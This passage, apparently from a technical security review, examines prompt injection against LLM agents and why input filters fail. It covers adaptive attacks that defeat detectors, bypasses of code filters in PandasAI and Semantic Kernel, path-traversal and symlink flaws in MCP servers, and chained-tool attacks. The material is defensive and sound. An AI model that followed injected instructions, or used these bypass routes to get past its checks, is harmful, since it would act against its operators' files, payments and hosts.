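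Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had earlier got past eight defences, with success rates above 50% against each. A trained detector that had caught 61% of the original attacks caught 1% of the adapted ones against one agent and 10% against another. The test had only 100 cases, used two small models and gave the attacker full access to their internals. With no defence, one of the agents had followed just 9% of the original attacks. The adapted attacks succeeded more than half the time against that agent too, so they must have become better at getting the model to follow them as well as at evading the check. Success rates in these studies always depend on both the check and the model.

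Ma and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker, who does not know which defence is in place and learns only whether an attempt worked. They tested ten defences on five models. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that operate websites. Some of these agents see only screenshots, while others also get a list of the page's buttons and fields. The table shows some checks that had worked against fixed attacks. Its rows come from different tests, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

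| Check | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adapted attacks that succeeded | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking text, or repeating the user's request | as low as 1% | over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard, with GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 28.0% | Ma and colleagues |
| PIGuard, with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 4.6% | Ma and colleagues |
| DataFilter (removes suspect passages), with GPT-4o-mini | 12.6% | 33.4% | Ma and colleagues |
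| SnapGuard, agent using screenshots and page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% | Zhang and colleagues |
| SnapGuard, agent using screenshots only | 24.3% | 78.3% | Zhang and colleagues |

PIGuard resisted the weaker attacker much better than it resisted the attacks in Nasr and colleagues' tests, and it did better still when protecting a more resistant model. But it also removed much of what the agents needed. With either PIGuard or Protect AI's detector in place, the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell by a quarter to a half.

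Zhang and colleagues report that adaptive attacks succeeded at an average rate of 91.87% across ten defence configurations for agents using only screenshots, and 91.99% across 11 for the other type. These averages are weaker evidence about the effect of adaptation than they seem, because the attacks succeeded in 92.0% and 89.3% of runs, respectively, with no defence and no adaptation, and most of the defences hardly lowered those rates. Many of the defences rely on a screenshot of the page, which does not show where a button leads. The configurations also included warnings in the prompt and guards on the agent's actions, and all the averages come from one model with 8 billion parameters.

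The stranger who writes to the purchasing company cannot see the assistant's replies or a detector's score, but this gives the company only limited protection. Many detectors are free to download, so an attacker can test messages on a private copy. Zhang and colleagues also took pages that had succeeded against one agent and showed them, unchanged, to agents based on two other models behind the same defences. On average, 84% to 95% of those attempts succeeded.

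Defenders can also adapt by retraining a detector on the attacks it missed. When Zhang and colleagues did this with one detector, the success rate of their original, unadapted attack pages fell from about 90% to zero. But the retrained detector also flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 76.7% for the other, up from 1.1% for both. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general.

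### The case for cheap checks

Supporters of input checks reply that most attackers are not this capable, and that a check can stop crude attacks with few resources and alert the operator to attempted attacks. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, calling detectors limited but useful because they block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

Two web surveys found many crude injections, which pattern filters are good at catching. In Khodayari and colleagues' full collection of 15,387 injections, 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases, and 99% of the injections directly told the model to abandon its task. Google likewise found little sophistication and no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. However, both surveys began by searching for well-known phrases, which would turn up crude attacks whether or not subtler ones were common, so they don't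 show what share of all attacks are crude. Google also counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, and expects attacks to become more sophisticated.

The harm a filter prevents also depends on the model behind it. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials on 13 models with injections found on the web. The models followed the injections in at most 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text, and in about 1% or less when the software preserved the page's structure. In Ma and colleagues' tests, fixed attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 0.3% of the time with no defence. A filter does more for a small or old model than for one like Haiku 4.5, where most of the attacks it blocks would have failed anyway.

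There is less evidence that input checks provide useful warnings. David C reasons that an attacker will probably need several attempts, so a company that logs the model's inputs, outputs and failed tool calls could notice an attack early. *Beyond Pattern Matching* describes software that applies this idea to detector scores. After ten texts from one source had scored just below the threshold, the software became stricter with that source and blocked a later text it would otherwise have passed. The test used planted inputs, and a company would have no record of attempts that an attacker had made elsewhere.

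Someone also has to sort through the flagged text. For its survey, Google used a pattern search to find candidates, had its Gemini model classify them, and gave the results to human reviewers. A company could handle flagged offers the same way, as long as the first step does not flag too many.

Relying on a low score is more dangerous than relying on an alarm. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines attacks that a detector scores as almost certainly harmless. If other software uses the score to decide how far to trust a document, the low score will lead it to trust a document that contains an attack. The purchasing company can safely use an alarm to send an offer to an employee before the assistant reads it, but it should not relax the path check or the sandbox when there is no alarm.

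## Why cleaning data at the entry point can move a bug downstream

Since no input check can reliably tell a hostile offer from an honest one, the purchasing company might clean every offer instead. Its software could strip out quotation marks, angle brackets and other characters with a special meaning in some computer language, to try to make the text harmless wherever it goes next. Web developers tried this long before anyone connected a language model to tools. The argument against it concerns interpreters, which are programs, such as databases, web browsers and Python, that read text by the rules of a language and act on it.

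1. Whether a piece of text is dangerous depends on the interpreter that reads it at the sink.
2. The programmer who writes the entry code usually cannot know which interpreter that will be.
3. Between the entry point and the sink, other code may decode the text, combine it with other text or rewrite it.
4. Text that is harmless after cleaning can therefore be dangerous when it reaches the sink.

*Don't try to sanitize input. Escape output* (2020) illustrates the first premise with a website that strips three characters from users' names because they are special in HTML, the language of web pages. The filter changes "Bob & Jane Smith" to "Bob Jane Smith", so a couple's name looks like one man's. It also leaves in quotation marks, which can be dangerous when the site inserts the name into a page's JavaScript. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, notes in its *Cross Site Scripting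 Prevention Cheat Sheet* that browsers parse the HTML, JavaScript, web addresses and style sheets in a page differently, so each needs its own treatment.

The second premise holds because the same name may go to a web page, a database and an email, and a colleague may add another destination years later. The third holds because a web address often arrives with some characters written as numeric codes. A filter at the entry point checks only the codes, and a later function turns them back into the characters the filter was meant to remove.

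Cleaning data at the entry point leaves the original flaw in place, because the code at the sink still mixes untrusted text with commands. The flaw now appears only when text arrives by a route the cleaning does not cover, and a reviewer who has seen the cleaning step may not look for the flaw.

### Validation, sanitisation, escaping and parameterisation

Programmers often use "sanitise" for several operations that protect in different ways. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that people often confuse validating input with escaping output. The surname O'Brien shows the difference, because it contains an apostrophe, which SQL databases use to mark the end of a piece of text.

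| Operation | What happens to O'Brien | What the programmer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | The software accepts or rejects the name as it stands | What a legitimate surname looks like |
| Sanitisation | The software changes it to OBrien | Which characters are dangerous at every later sink |
| Escaping | The software marks the apostrophe as ordinary text, and the database removes the mark on reading it | Which interpreter comes next, and its exact rules |
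| Parameterisation | The software sends the name unchanged, separately from the command | Which command to run, before the name arrives |

Any sensible validation rule for names has to accept O'Brien, so the apostrophe still reaches the database. For this reason, OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* warns that validated data is not necessarily safe to join into a query. Sanitisation removes the apostrophe but damages the name. GitHub (2022) ranks sanitisation as the least effective technique, though better than nothing. The US government alert *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (CISA and FBI, 2024) calls it brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often possible to bypass.

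Escaping preserves the name, but it works only if the programmer follows the rules of the right interpreter. OWASP strongly discourages it as the main defence for databases, because the rules vary between products and a better method exists. But for web pages, OWASP tells developers to pass every variable through an encoding function suited to its place in the page.

The better method for databases is parameterisation. The programmer writes the command first, with a placeholder for the value:

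`SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = ?`

In a parameterised query, the database receives the name separately from the command and compares it with the stored names, whatever characters it contains, so no code has to recognise a dangerous name. However, a placeholder cannot stand for a table, a column or a sort order, so OWASP advises developers to have the code choose these from a fixed list. Parameterisation also doesn't stop an attacker from submitting a legal value they aren't entitled to use, such as another customer's name, and the database account still needs narrow permissions.

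It also protects only the queries that use it. MySQL, a widely used database, has offered the technique since 2004. Twenty years later, CISA and the FBI issued their alert because attackers had used SQL injection against a file-transfer product, affecting thousands of organisations. The agencies described this class of flaw as still prevalent.

### Magic quotes

PHP, a programming language for websites, once had a feature called "magic quotes" that escaped all input automatically and was on by default for years. It put a backslash before every apostrophe, double quotation mark, backslash and null character that a visitor submitted, before the programmer's own code ran. A beginner could then join a visitor's name to a database query, often without causing a problem.

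*Magic Quotes* (2005), a column in the programmers' magazine PHP Architect, makes three objections to escaping data on entry. Escaping first complicates validation, because every rule has to allow for the added backslashes. It also prepares the data for one use, so code that needs the data for anything else has to undo the change. The third objection is that the escaping was not thorough enough to count as a safeguard for any purpose. Some databases expect a doubled apostrophe instead of a backslash, and a backslash does not protect values that the query leaves unquoted, which usually includes numbers.

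Users could see the results of the second problem. *Why not to use Magic Quotes*, a page in the PHP manual, mentions emails sent from web forms that arrived with stray backslashes in the text.

The manual also defended the feature, saying it reduced the risk from beginners' code. PHP Architect argued instead that it made applications less secure by hiding mistakes. Without the feature, the first customer named O'Brien would cause a database error, and the programmer would discover that the query was unsafe.

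The removal of magic quotes gives some support to both sides. Olson (2008), in *Request for Comments*, proposed phasing the feature out and noted that many people used it or simply left it on. Convissor (2011), in *Request for Comments*, called it a common misconception that magic quotes "isn't a safety feature". Convissor considered the people who relied on the feature misguided, but said that turning it off without an explicit warning would open security holes, because some of them relied on it without knowing. So magic quotes must have been stopping some attacks. They had also let unsafe queries go unnoticed, so removing one setting could expose them. PHP's developers deprecated the feature in version 5.3 and removed it in 5.4.

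By February 2000, a user had asked on PHP's bug tracker for placeholders in queries, an alternative to escaping data on entry. A developer replied that anyone who disliked magic quotes could leave them off and escape the values by hand.

### Second-order injection

Escaping lasts only until the first interpreter reads the value. Suppose a supplier registers on the purchasing company's website under a name that contains an apostrophe:

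1. The website escapes the name and inserts it into the command that stores a new supplier.
2. The database removes the escape mark, as it should, and stores the name exactly as the supplier typed it.
3. A month later, a reporting program reads the name and joins it to another query. Its programmer did not escape it, because it came from the company's own database.
4. The database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and reads whatever follows as part of the command.

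A harmless name makes the report fail with an error, but a malicious one may make the database run an attacker's command. This is second-order injection, in which data that one program stored safely does harm when another program reuses it. Testers can easily miss it because the registration page shows nothing wrong when they submit a malicious name. The remedy is to use parameterised queries everywhere, including for values from the company's own records.

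The same pattern occurs when the purchasing assistant rereads its saved summary. Even if the company checks every file the assistant reads, not only the suppliers' documents, the model may have reworded the stranger's instruction in a way the check no longer recognises.

### When a model rewrites the text

The third premise applies more strongly to agents than to websites. An ordinary web application changes text in ways a programmer can list, such as decoding it or joining it to other text, whereas a model composes new text. The company could strip every quotation mark from its suppliers' offers, and the assistant would still put quotation marks into its scripts, because scripts need them. An instruction in plain words contains no special characters to remove, and the model adds the syntax when it writes the tool call.

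Software that receives a model's output therefore has to handle it as carefully as a visitor's input. In their survey of web security, *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) class the failure to do so as an "output-to-execution" vulnerability. They map it to two older weaknesses in MITRE's catalogue: improper escaping of output and the rebuilding of program objects from untrusted data.

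In two published flaws, the developers had placed a check after the model and just before the code ran, which is a much better position than the entry point. The checks still failed because each tried to recognise dangerous Python by its text.

### PandasAI

PandasAI is an open-source library that lets people ask questions about their data in ordinary language. A language model turns the question into Python code, which the library runs to produce the answer. PandasAI's developers included a filter to keep dangerous operations out of the generated code.

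NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, examined the library while reviewing an internal analytics tool. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* explains that the team got past the filter because trusted libraries had imported untrusted ones. The generated code could reach the untrusted functions through the trusted libraries.

According to CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025), the flaw affected version 2.4.3 and earlier. Anyone who could type to the tool could run code of their choice with the permissions of the PandasAI process. The note traces this to the library's implicit trust in any code that the agent generated. The flaw is registered as CVE-2024-12366, and NVIDIA gives these dates:

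| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 April 2023 | An outside researcher publicly reports the initial issue |
| 27 June 2024 | NVIDIA reports further issues to the maintainers |
| 16 July 2024 | The maintainers release mitigations for the attack that NVIDIA demonstrated |
| 22 October 2024 | NVIDIA brings in the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the disclosure of flaws |
| 20 November 2024 | PandasAI confirms that its mitigations address the first demonstration |
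| 25 November 2024 | NVIDIA shares an updated demonstration of the remaining bypasses |
| 11 February 2025 | The CERT Coordination Center issues the CVE entry |

PandasAI's confirmation and the new demonstration were only five days apart. The July patch dealt with the attack the maintainers had seen but left other routes to the same operation open. The CVE entry came nearly two years after the first public report. The dates do not show how hard the later bypasses were to find, or whether anyone used them against a real system.

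The maintainers then went beyond patching the filter. CERT Coordination Center lists a sandbox and a new setting with three security levels (standard, advanced and none). NVIDIA reports that the maintainers also added a check in which a language model reviews the generated code, but NVIDIA expects attackers to be able to bypass that too. The sandbox runs the code in a container, separate from the main application. It came as an extension, so companies already using PandasAI had to set it up before it protected them.

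NVIDIA concludes that a sandbox is the only reliable boundary for generated code. The case gives good evidence against the filter, which failed before and after a patch, but less evidence for the sandbox, because NVIDIA reports no attempt to break out of it. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in the advice, since the same article recommends the company's own software for sandboxing and for checking model output.

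### Semantic Kernel's search filter

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. Microsoft uses a hotel finder to explain a flaw in the component that searches records held in memory. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls the search tool with "Paris" as the city. The framework inserted that value into the source code of a one-line Python function that compared it with each hotel's city, then evaluated the code. As in SQL injection, a value could close the quoted string early and continue as code. An attacker who influenced the model's choice of city could therefore run programs on the host.

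The developers had anticipated this danger, so the framework parsed the text into a syntax tree, which shows how the parts of an expression fit together, before evaluating it. It accepted only a single one-line function and rejected any that contained a name on a blocklist. It then ran the function with Python's built-in functions removed.

Microsoft's researchers got past all three measures. They put the harmful code inside a valid one-line function, so it had the right outer form, and used names that were missing from the blocklist. Removing the built-in functions did not stop them, because ordinary Python objects give access to the same abilities in other ways. They also noticed that the check ignored one way of referring to part of an object, although their attack did not need it.

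The repaired version permits only listed kinds of expression at the point of evaluation, such as comparisons, logical operators, arithmetic and fixed values. An expression may call only functions on a second list, and the only bare name it may contain is the one for the record being compared. The developers also kept a blocklist covering attributes that lead from an object to its class and onwards.

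Public records of the flaw describe the repair less fully than Microsoft does. GitLab's advisory, *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), says version 1.39.4 fixes the flaw and links to a change that blocks dangerous attribute names. Miggo's *CVE-2026-26030*, an entry in the security company's database, also describes a new blocklist. Both are consistent with Microsoft's account if that change was one part of the repair, but a developer who read only these entries could conclude that a longer blocklist was enough.

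The framework did not need to evaluate text for a comparison this simple. Ordinary code could take "Paris" as a value and compare it with each record, as a parameterised query does. The general advice from NVIDIA's red team is to avoid evaluating model output as code, to map the model's response to a set of permitted functions, and to use an isolated sandbox if an application has to run generated code. Microsoft, which also disclosed a flaw in the framework's file-transfer function, tells developers to treat any tool parameter that a model can influence as if an attacker controlled it.

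### Why blocklists fail in flexible languages

A blocklist works only if it covers every way of reaching the harmful operation, and in Python nobody can list them all. A program can assemble a name from pieces while it runs, so the name never appears in the text the filter examines. An object also gives access to its class, and through the class to other parts of the language. Importing a library gives access to the libraries it loads, so a routine update can open a new route even if the filter stays the same.

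Filtering also has a theoretical limit. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will perform a given operation. Every filter must therefore misclassify some programs or leave some undecided. An allowlist rejects the programs it does not recognise, including some harmless ones.

A short allowlist removes nothing that hotel search users want, because a search needs little more than comparisons. It removes much more for PandasAI users, who choose the tool because it can write analyses that its developers never thought of, and such an analysis may call many functions from large libraries. Allowing whole libraries does not solve the problem, because it also allows whatever a program can reach through them. The CERT Coordination Center names allowed lists among the restrictions that NVIDIA's team bypassed. An allowlist protects only when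 developers can check each permitted item and everything it gives access to. This is rarely practical for open-ended code, so developers have to restrict what the code can reach while it runs.

Blocklists can still be useful. GitHub considers them weaker than allowlists but able to stop many attacks. In the repaired Semantic Kernel, a missing blocklist entry is not enough to let an attacker in, because the expression must also pass the allowlists.

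### Parsing into a typed value

Defenders of early checks have a good reply to the argument about interpreters. Suppose the company's software reads the delivery date in an offer, converts it to a date value and discards the original text. If the program later writes out that value in a standard format, the result is not a command to a database, a browser or Python. The first premise then creates no problem, because the programmer at the entry point does not need to know which of these sinks will receive the date.

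OWASP accepts this reasoning. It advises that input is safe to use in building a query once the program has converted it to a date, a number, a yes-or-no value or an item from a fixed list. MITRE suggests a more general version called language-theoretic security. Programmers define the permitted input as a formal language and write a parser that recognises only that language. The parser forms a separate layer between the raw input and the rest of the program. If parsing code is scattered through the program, different parts may read the same input differently.

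Typed values work because they leave an attacker little choice. If the parser accepts only real dates within the next two years, the attacker can pick one of about 730 values, which is less than 10 bits of information. A 200-character free-text note using the 95 printable ASCII characters can carry about 1,300 bits, which is ample room for an instruction.

The protection from parsing depends on later code using the parsed result, because code that goes back to the original text may read something the parser did not. The type also has to be narrower than a recognised format. GitHub points out that email standards permit addresses that can carry a malicious payload, so a program can correctly accept an address as valid and still pass on an attack.

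A parser also cannot check whether a value is true. If the purchasing assistant reads several offers in one prompt, a stranger's paragraph in one of them might lead the model to report a competitor's price incorrectly. The wrong price is still a number, so the parser accepts it.

Typed values can also limit what an injection does inside an agent. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes a design in which one agent reads untrusted data and another chooses the actions. The reading agent may send the other only values of certain types, such as numbers, and the application's designer decides which types a task needs. The design bars free text between the two agents because that text could carry an injection.

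Early sanitisation is also reasonable when the programmer already knows the sink. Some websites let their users write HTML, and escaping it would make the browser show the tags as plain text. For these sites, *Don't try to sanitize input. Escape output* recommends permitting only listed tags and attributes, using a well-tested library, and storing the cleaned result. The second premise does not apply, because the programmer knows that a browser will display the text as HTML.

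Most free text is too varied for such a narrow rule. An offer may contain product names, delivery conditions, quotations from a contract and an apology for a delay, and no list of permitted characters can separate these from an attack. This need not matter at a conventional sink, because a parameterised query can store any text safely and a web page can display it after encoding.

Neither remedy is available when the next interpreter is a language model, because it does not keep data separate from instructions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an assistant that commits to a plan, then reads a calendar and sends an email about what it found. An injection in the calendar can't add a step to the plan, but it can still change the email's contents.

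The purchasing company can therefore convert prices, currencies and delivery dates to typed values as each offer arrives, and keep the product descriptions as text that its software only stores and displays. But if the assistant later reads those descriptions, a model will interpret them again, and correct handling by the database and the web page will not have made that any safer.

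## Checking file paths

The path in a tool call is easier to judge than the prose of an offer because only the operating system will interpret it, and the system's rules are documented. A path check can therefore test whether the file the system will open is inside a permitted folder, such as the purchasing assistant's project folder, `/work/offers`. Most errors in path checks come from testing the text of the path instead of the file it leads to.

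### A path is a name

A path is made up of components separated by slashes, and the operating system follows them one at a time. A component is usually the name of a file or folder, but `..` means the parent folder, so `june/../may/offer.pdf` normally leads to the same file as `may/offer.pdf`. With enough `..` components, a path that starts in the project folder ends outside it.

A symbolic link is a small file that contains another path, which the system then follows. Such a link in the project folder can point anywhere on the disk. A hard link is a second name for an existing file. Neither name is the original, so resolving one path doesn't reveal the other.

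Letter case also matters, because Windows and macOS normally treat `Offers` and `offers` as the same folder, while Linux treats them as two. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025), a post for developers of the Go programming language, explains that certain file names on Windows refer to devices such as the console. A Windows path that begins with a single backslash is also not absolute, because it depends on the current drive.

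Links and `..` can also interact. A programmer might have the check simplify `a/../b` to `b` by deleting text. On Windows that is correct, even if `a` does not exist. On Unix systems, including Linux and macOS, `a` may be a link to a directory elsewhere on the disk. In that case, `..` means the parent of that directory, so the check may approve one file while the system opens another.

An unexpected spelling of a path does more harm under a blocklist, which lets through any path it doesn't recognise. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets users set rules that forbid access to particular files. OSV's *GHSA-66m2-gx93-v996* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports that Claude Code ignored symbolic links when it applied these rules, so a link could give access to a forbidden file. The entry rates the flaw's severity as low, at 2.3 out of 10. Four months later, GCVE's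 *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) recorded another flaw involving links and the same kind of rule.

### The steps of a sound check

A sound check has three steps:

1. **Resolve the path to its canonical form.** The program has the operating system follow every link and relative segment, and does the same for the permitted folder. If the assistant wants to create a new file, there is nothing to resolve yet, so the program resolves the parent folder and adds the new name.
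2. **Compare whole components.** The resolved path must begin with the components `work` and `offers`, in that order. It is not enough for its text to begin with the characters `/work/offers`.
3. **Open the object that was checked.** The program must not go back to the original path, or let other code interpret the path again.

The table shows why comparing leading characters fails when a program applies it to the path as the model wrote it.

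| Requested path | Begins with the characters `/work/offers`? | Leads to a file inside the folder? |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary file in the folder | Yes | Yes |
| A file in `/work/offers-signed`, a neighbouring folder | Yes | No |
| A path that leaves the folder through relative segments | Yes | No |
| A link in the folder that points to the payroll records | Yes | No |
| The folder written in capitals, on Windows | No | Yes |

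Resolving the path first corrects the third and fourth rows, but correcting the second requires comparing paths component by component. For the last row, the program has to follow the disk's rules on upper and lower case. Converting everything to lower case on Linux would make the check treat two different folders as the same one.

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) describes a path-checking flaw in Anthropic's Git server, which gives agents tools for managing versions of source code. The user could restrict the server to one repository, but the server did not correctly check that requested paths were inside it. Anthropic fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-68145, in version 2025.12.17.

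The permitted folder must also come from the operator. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) analyses another flaw in the Git server, where one tool could turn any writable folder into a repository. The server's other tools could then work on the files there without leaving the repository. A check that compared their paths only with the repository's folder would have allowed this, because the caller had chosen that folder. Anthropic removed the tool that created the repositories.

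### Time of check and time of use

After the first two steps, the program has approved the text of a path. If somebody replaces one of the folders in the path with a link before the program opens the file, the same text leads somewhere else. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic problem and says that a pathname "is not a stable reference to a specific file object".

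An attacker can exploit the gap only by changing what a name refers to. The stranger who writes to the purchasing company has no access to its disk, but the assistant's scripts do if the sandbox lets them write to the project folder. An attacker could also send an archive, because a program that unpacks one may create a link and then write the next file through it. Neil considers path validation sufficient when attackers have no access to the file system. The company could rely on path validation if suppliers sent only plain documents and the assistant ran no scripts.

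Checking twice or checking faster shortens the gap but does not remove it. Operating systems offer a better method. The program first opens the permitted folder and receives a handle, which on Unix continues to refer to that folder even if somebody renames it. The program then uses the handle to open a file by its path relative to that folder.

The usual Unix call for opening a file relative to a folder, `openat`, still accepts absolute paths, `..` segments that leave the folder and links that point outside it, according to Go's proposal for a safer version. Linux 5.6 added a stricter call, documented in the Linux man-pages project's *openat2(2)*. With its `RESOLVE_BENEATH` option, the kernel (the core of the operating system) refuses to open the file if any component of the path leads outside the folder. The kernel checks the path as it opens the file, so an attacker cannot change where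 the path leads between the two steps. If another program is moving folders during the call and the kernel cannot confirm that a `..` segment stayed inside, it returns an error, and the calling program may try again.

Even operating system developers have made mistakes here. According to the same manual page, an earlier option of this kind in FreeBSD, another Unix system, had a well-known bug that made it effectively insecure. FreeBSD 13 introduced a replacement based on the Linux version.

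Go 1.24 offers this protection through the `os.Root` type, which also works on Windows. However, `os.Root` does not stop a path from crossing into another disk that an administrator has attached inside the folder. According to Go's source code, it also does not block access to device files or the special files in `/proc`. Neil warns that the race remains when Go runs on Node.js, a JavaScript platform, because Node.js has no equivalent of `openat`.

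### Two flaws in the reference filesystem server

Anthropic's filesystem server is a reference implementation for the Model Context Protocol, which other developers can use as an example. It runs on Node.js and gives a language model tools for reading, writing and listing files. The user names the permitted folders when starting the server. On 30 March 2025, Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate reported two flaws in the server's path check. Anthropic acknowledged the report on 1 May and released a fix for both flaws on 1 July.

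OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) covers the first flaw and OSV's *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025) the second. The classes in the table come from MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses.

| | CVE-2025-53110 | CVE-2025-53109 |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Path traversal (CWE-22) | Link following (CWE-59) |
| Severity | 7.3, high | 7.3, high |
| Error | The server compared leading characters | After refusing a link's target, the server approved the link because of the folder it was in |
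| Missing step | Comparing whole components | Opening the object that was checked |
| Fixed in | 2025.7.1 | 2025.7.1 |

The first flaw let a caller reach any neighbouring folder whose name began with the name of a permitted one, as with `/work/offers-signed`.

The second is more instructive because the developers had thought of links. The server resolved each link, compared its target with the permitted folders and raised an error if the target lay outside them. This error should have ended the request, but the code that handled it had been written for new files, for which checking the parent folder is correct. That code checked the folder containing the link, found that it was permitted and returned the link's path as approved. The server then opened the link's target, a file outside the permitted folders.

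Cymulate combined the flaws to read and write files anywhere the server's permissions allowed. It then used that access to run a program of its choice. In the code Cymulate published, even when the check correctly approved a request, it returned a path for the server to open later, so fixing both flaws would still have left a gap between checking a path and using it.

The OSV advisories give 0.6.3 as the first safe version in the older numbering, but OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) gives 0.6.4. All three records recommend 2025.7.1.

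A month after the fix, OSV's *GHSA-pmw4-pwvc-3hx2* (2025) reported the same prefix error in Claude Code, which had compared leading characters instead of canonical paths. The advisory rated the error's severity at 7.7.

### When a model deliberates between check and use

In ordinary software, the gap between checking something and using it is often a tiny fraction of a second. With an agent, the gap may be several seconds, because the model has to produce its next tool call before it can act on what it saw. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers on the security of what agents execute and found only two about such gaps.

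Three groups have measured the interval:

| Agent | Interval | Length | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with workplace messaging tools | Between two dependent tool calls | 1.70 seconds on average | Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap* |
| Browser agents | One reasoning step | Typically 5 to 15 seconds | Jiang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a desktop | From screenshot to click | 6.51 seconds on average, from 3.18 to 13.23 | Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* |

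The desktop figure comes from only ten tasks, but Xu cites a similar range for agents on Android phones, 4.18 to 15.43 seconds. The last two rows concern screens and web pages that change before the agent clicks. They apply to files only to the extent that the delay comes from the model, which also needs time to choose a file operation.

The time the model spends deliberating does not affect the path check if the file-writing tool checks the path when it opens the file, because the model has finished deliberating by then. The delay matters if the software checks the path when the assistant first lists the folder, or when an employee approves a plan, and then relies on that result.

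The model's own decision can still be out of date. Suppose the assistant reads a draft summary and decides to overwrite it, but a colleague saves the final version under the same name first. The path is still permitted, so the check approves the write and the assistant overwrites the colleague's work. Lilienthal and Hong examined 66 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks and found 56 in which a later call relied on something that might have changed since an earlier one.

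Telling the model to be careful hardly helps. Lilienthal and Hong rewrote users' requests to discourage vulnerable plans, and the number of such plans fell from 55 to 53. Jiang and colleagues warned one agent in its instructions about changing pages and saw no measurable improvement.

Changes to the surrounding software worked better. Lilienthal and Hong joined pairs of dependent calls into single tools, which cut the average interval to 0.07 seconds. But their software has to recognise the dangerous pairs, and it detected only 14% of the vulnerable sequences the agent planned. With all their defences in place, the share of runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks. Jiang and colleagues had the agent's software check for changes to the page immediately before each click. This stopped all 14 of their test cases, each run ten times, and left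 a gap of about 0.13 seconds. Similarly, the purchasing company's file-writing tool could refuse a write if the file has changed since the assistant last read it.

### Is path checking a solved problem?

The errors in path checking are decades old, and a developer who uses `openat2` or `os.Root` avoids most of them without writing a check. Experienced programmers may therefore object that none of this needs research, and they are right about the method.

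But many tools that agents use do not follow the method. Of the 24 published vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol software that He and colleagues collected, five are path traversal. Huang and colleagues used a language model to scan 4,292 of the protocol's servers and flagged possible path flaws in 2,818. Of the scan's 10,304 findings, 61.6% involved a check that looked possible to bypass, and 36.4% involved no check.

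These are cases that a model flagged as suspect, and some involve web addresses and would expose no local file. The researchers therefore tested selected cases by running them. They planted a file of fake credentials outside the folders that a tool needed, then tried to make the tool reveal it. They confirmed 150 cases, of which 38 involved getting past an existing check. By this stricter count, missing checks are a bigger problem than faulty ones. In 144 of the 150 cases, a plain path worked without being hidden in a specially prepared document. A weakness of the study is that a language model helped determine which folders each tool needed, and the researchers did not measure how often it was right.

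One reason is that the protocol's software kit for TypeScript, a language related to JavaScript, includes no function for keeping a path inside a folder, so developers write their own. Huang and colleagues found that flawed checks were most common in Node.js servers, while Python servers more often had no check. A shared, well-tested function would help both groups, but until developers adopt one, the purchasing company cannot assume that a server it installs checks paths properly. It can inspect how the server opens files, or run the server under an account that can access only the permitted folder.

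### What a correct path check cannot decide

Even a correct path check tests only a file's location, not what its contents will cause when a person or program reads them.

Suppose the project folder also contains a list of approved suppliers, which the company's payment program reads every Friday. A paragraph that a stranger wrote in an offer leads the assistant to add a line to the list. The change passes every path check because the path resolves to a file inside `/work/offers`, the components match, and the tool opens the file it checked. Nothing harmful happens until Friday, when the payment program, which doesn't process the offer itself, pays the wrong company. If a program on the host runs the changed file instead of reading it, the stranger may be able to run code on the host.

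In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 10,121 Model Context Protocol servers for such combinations. In their leading example, one tool writes files and another runs commands. The second tool rejects dangerous commands, but it checks only the command's text, not the contents of a file that the command runs. Each tool looks reasonable when reviewed separately.

Their scanner reported 8,422 possible chains of this general kind, in which one tool prepares something that another tool makes harmful. These made up 31% of all its reports, a share that reflects how the scanner works more than how common the flaw is. The researchers examined the reports for a sample of 100 servers by hand and confirmed 19 of the 20 chains. When they ran only the last tool in each confirmed chain, the harmful effect never occurred, so the earlier step was necessary.

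The company can still limit this kind of harm by setting different path-check rules for reading and writing. The assistant needs to read everything in the project folder, but the company could let it write only to a subfolder that no other program uses. The assistant then couldn't change the list of approved suppliers. It could still put a false statement in the summary, because the summary belongs in that subfolder, and employees will read it there.

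## Sandboxing and what crosses its boundary

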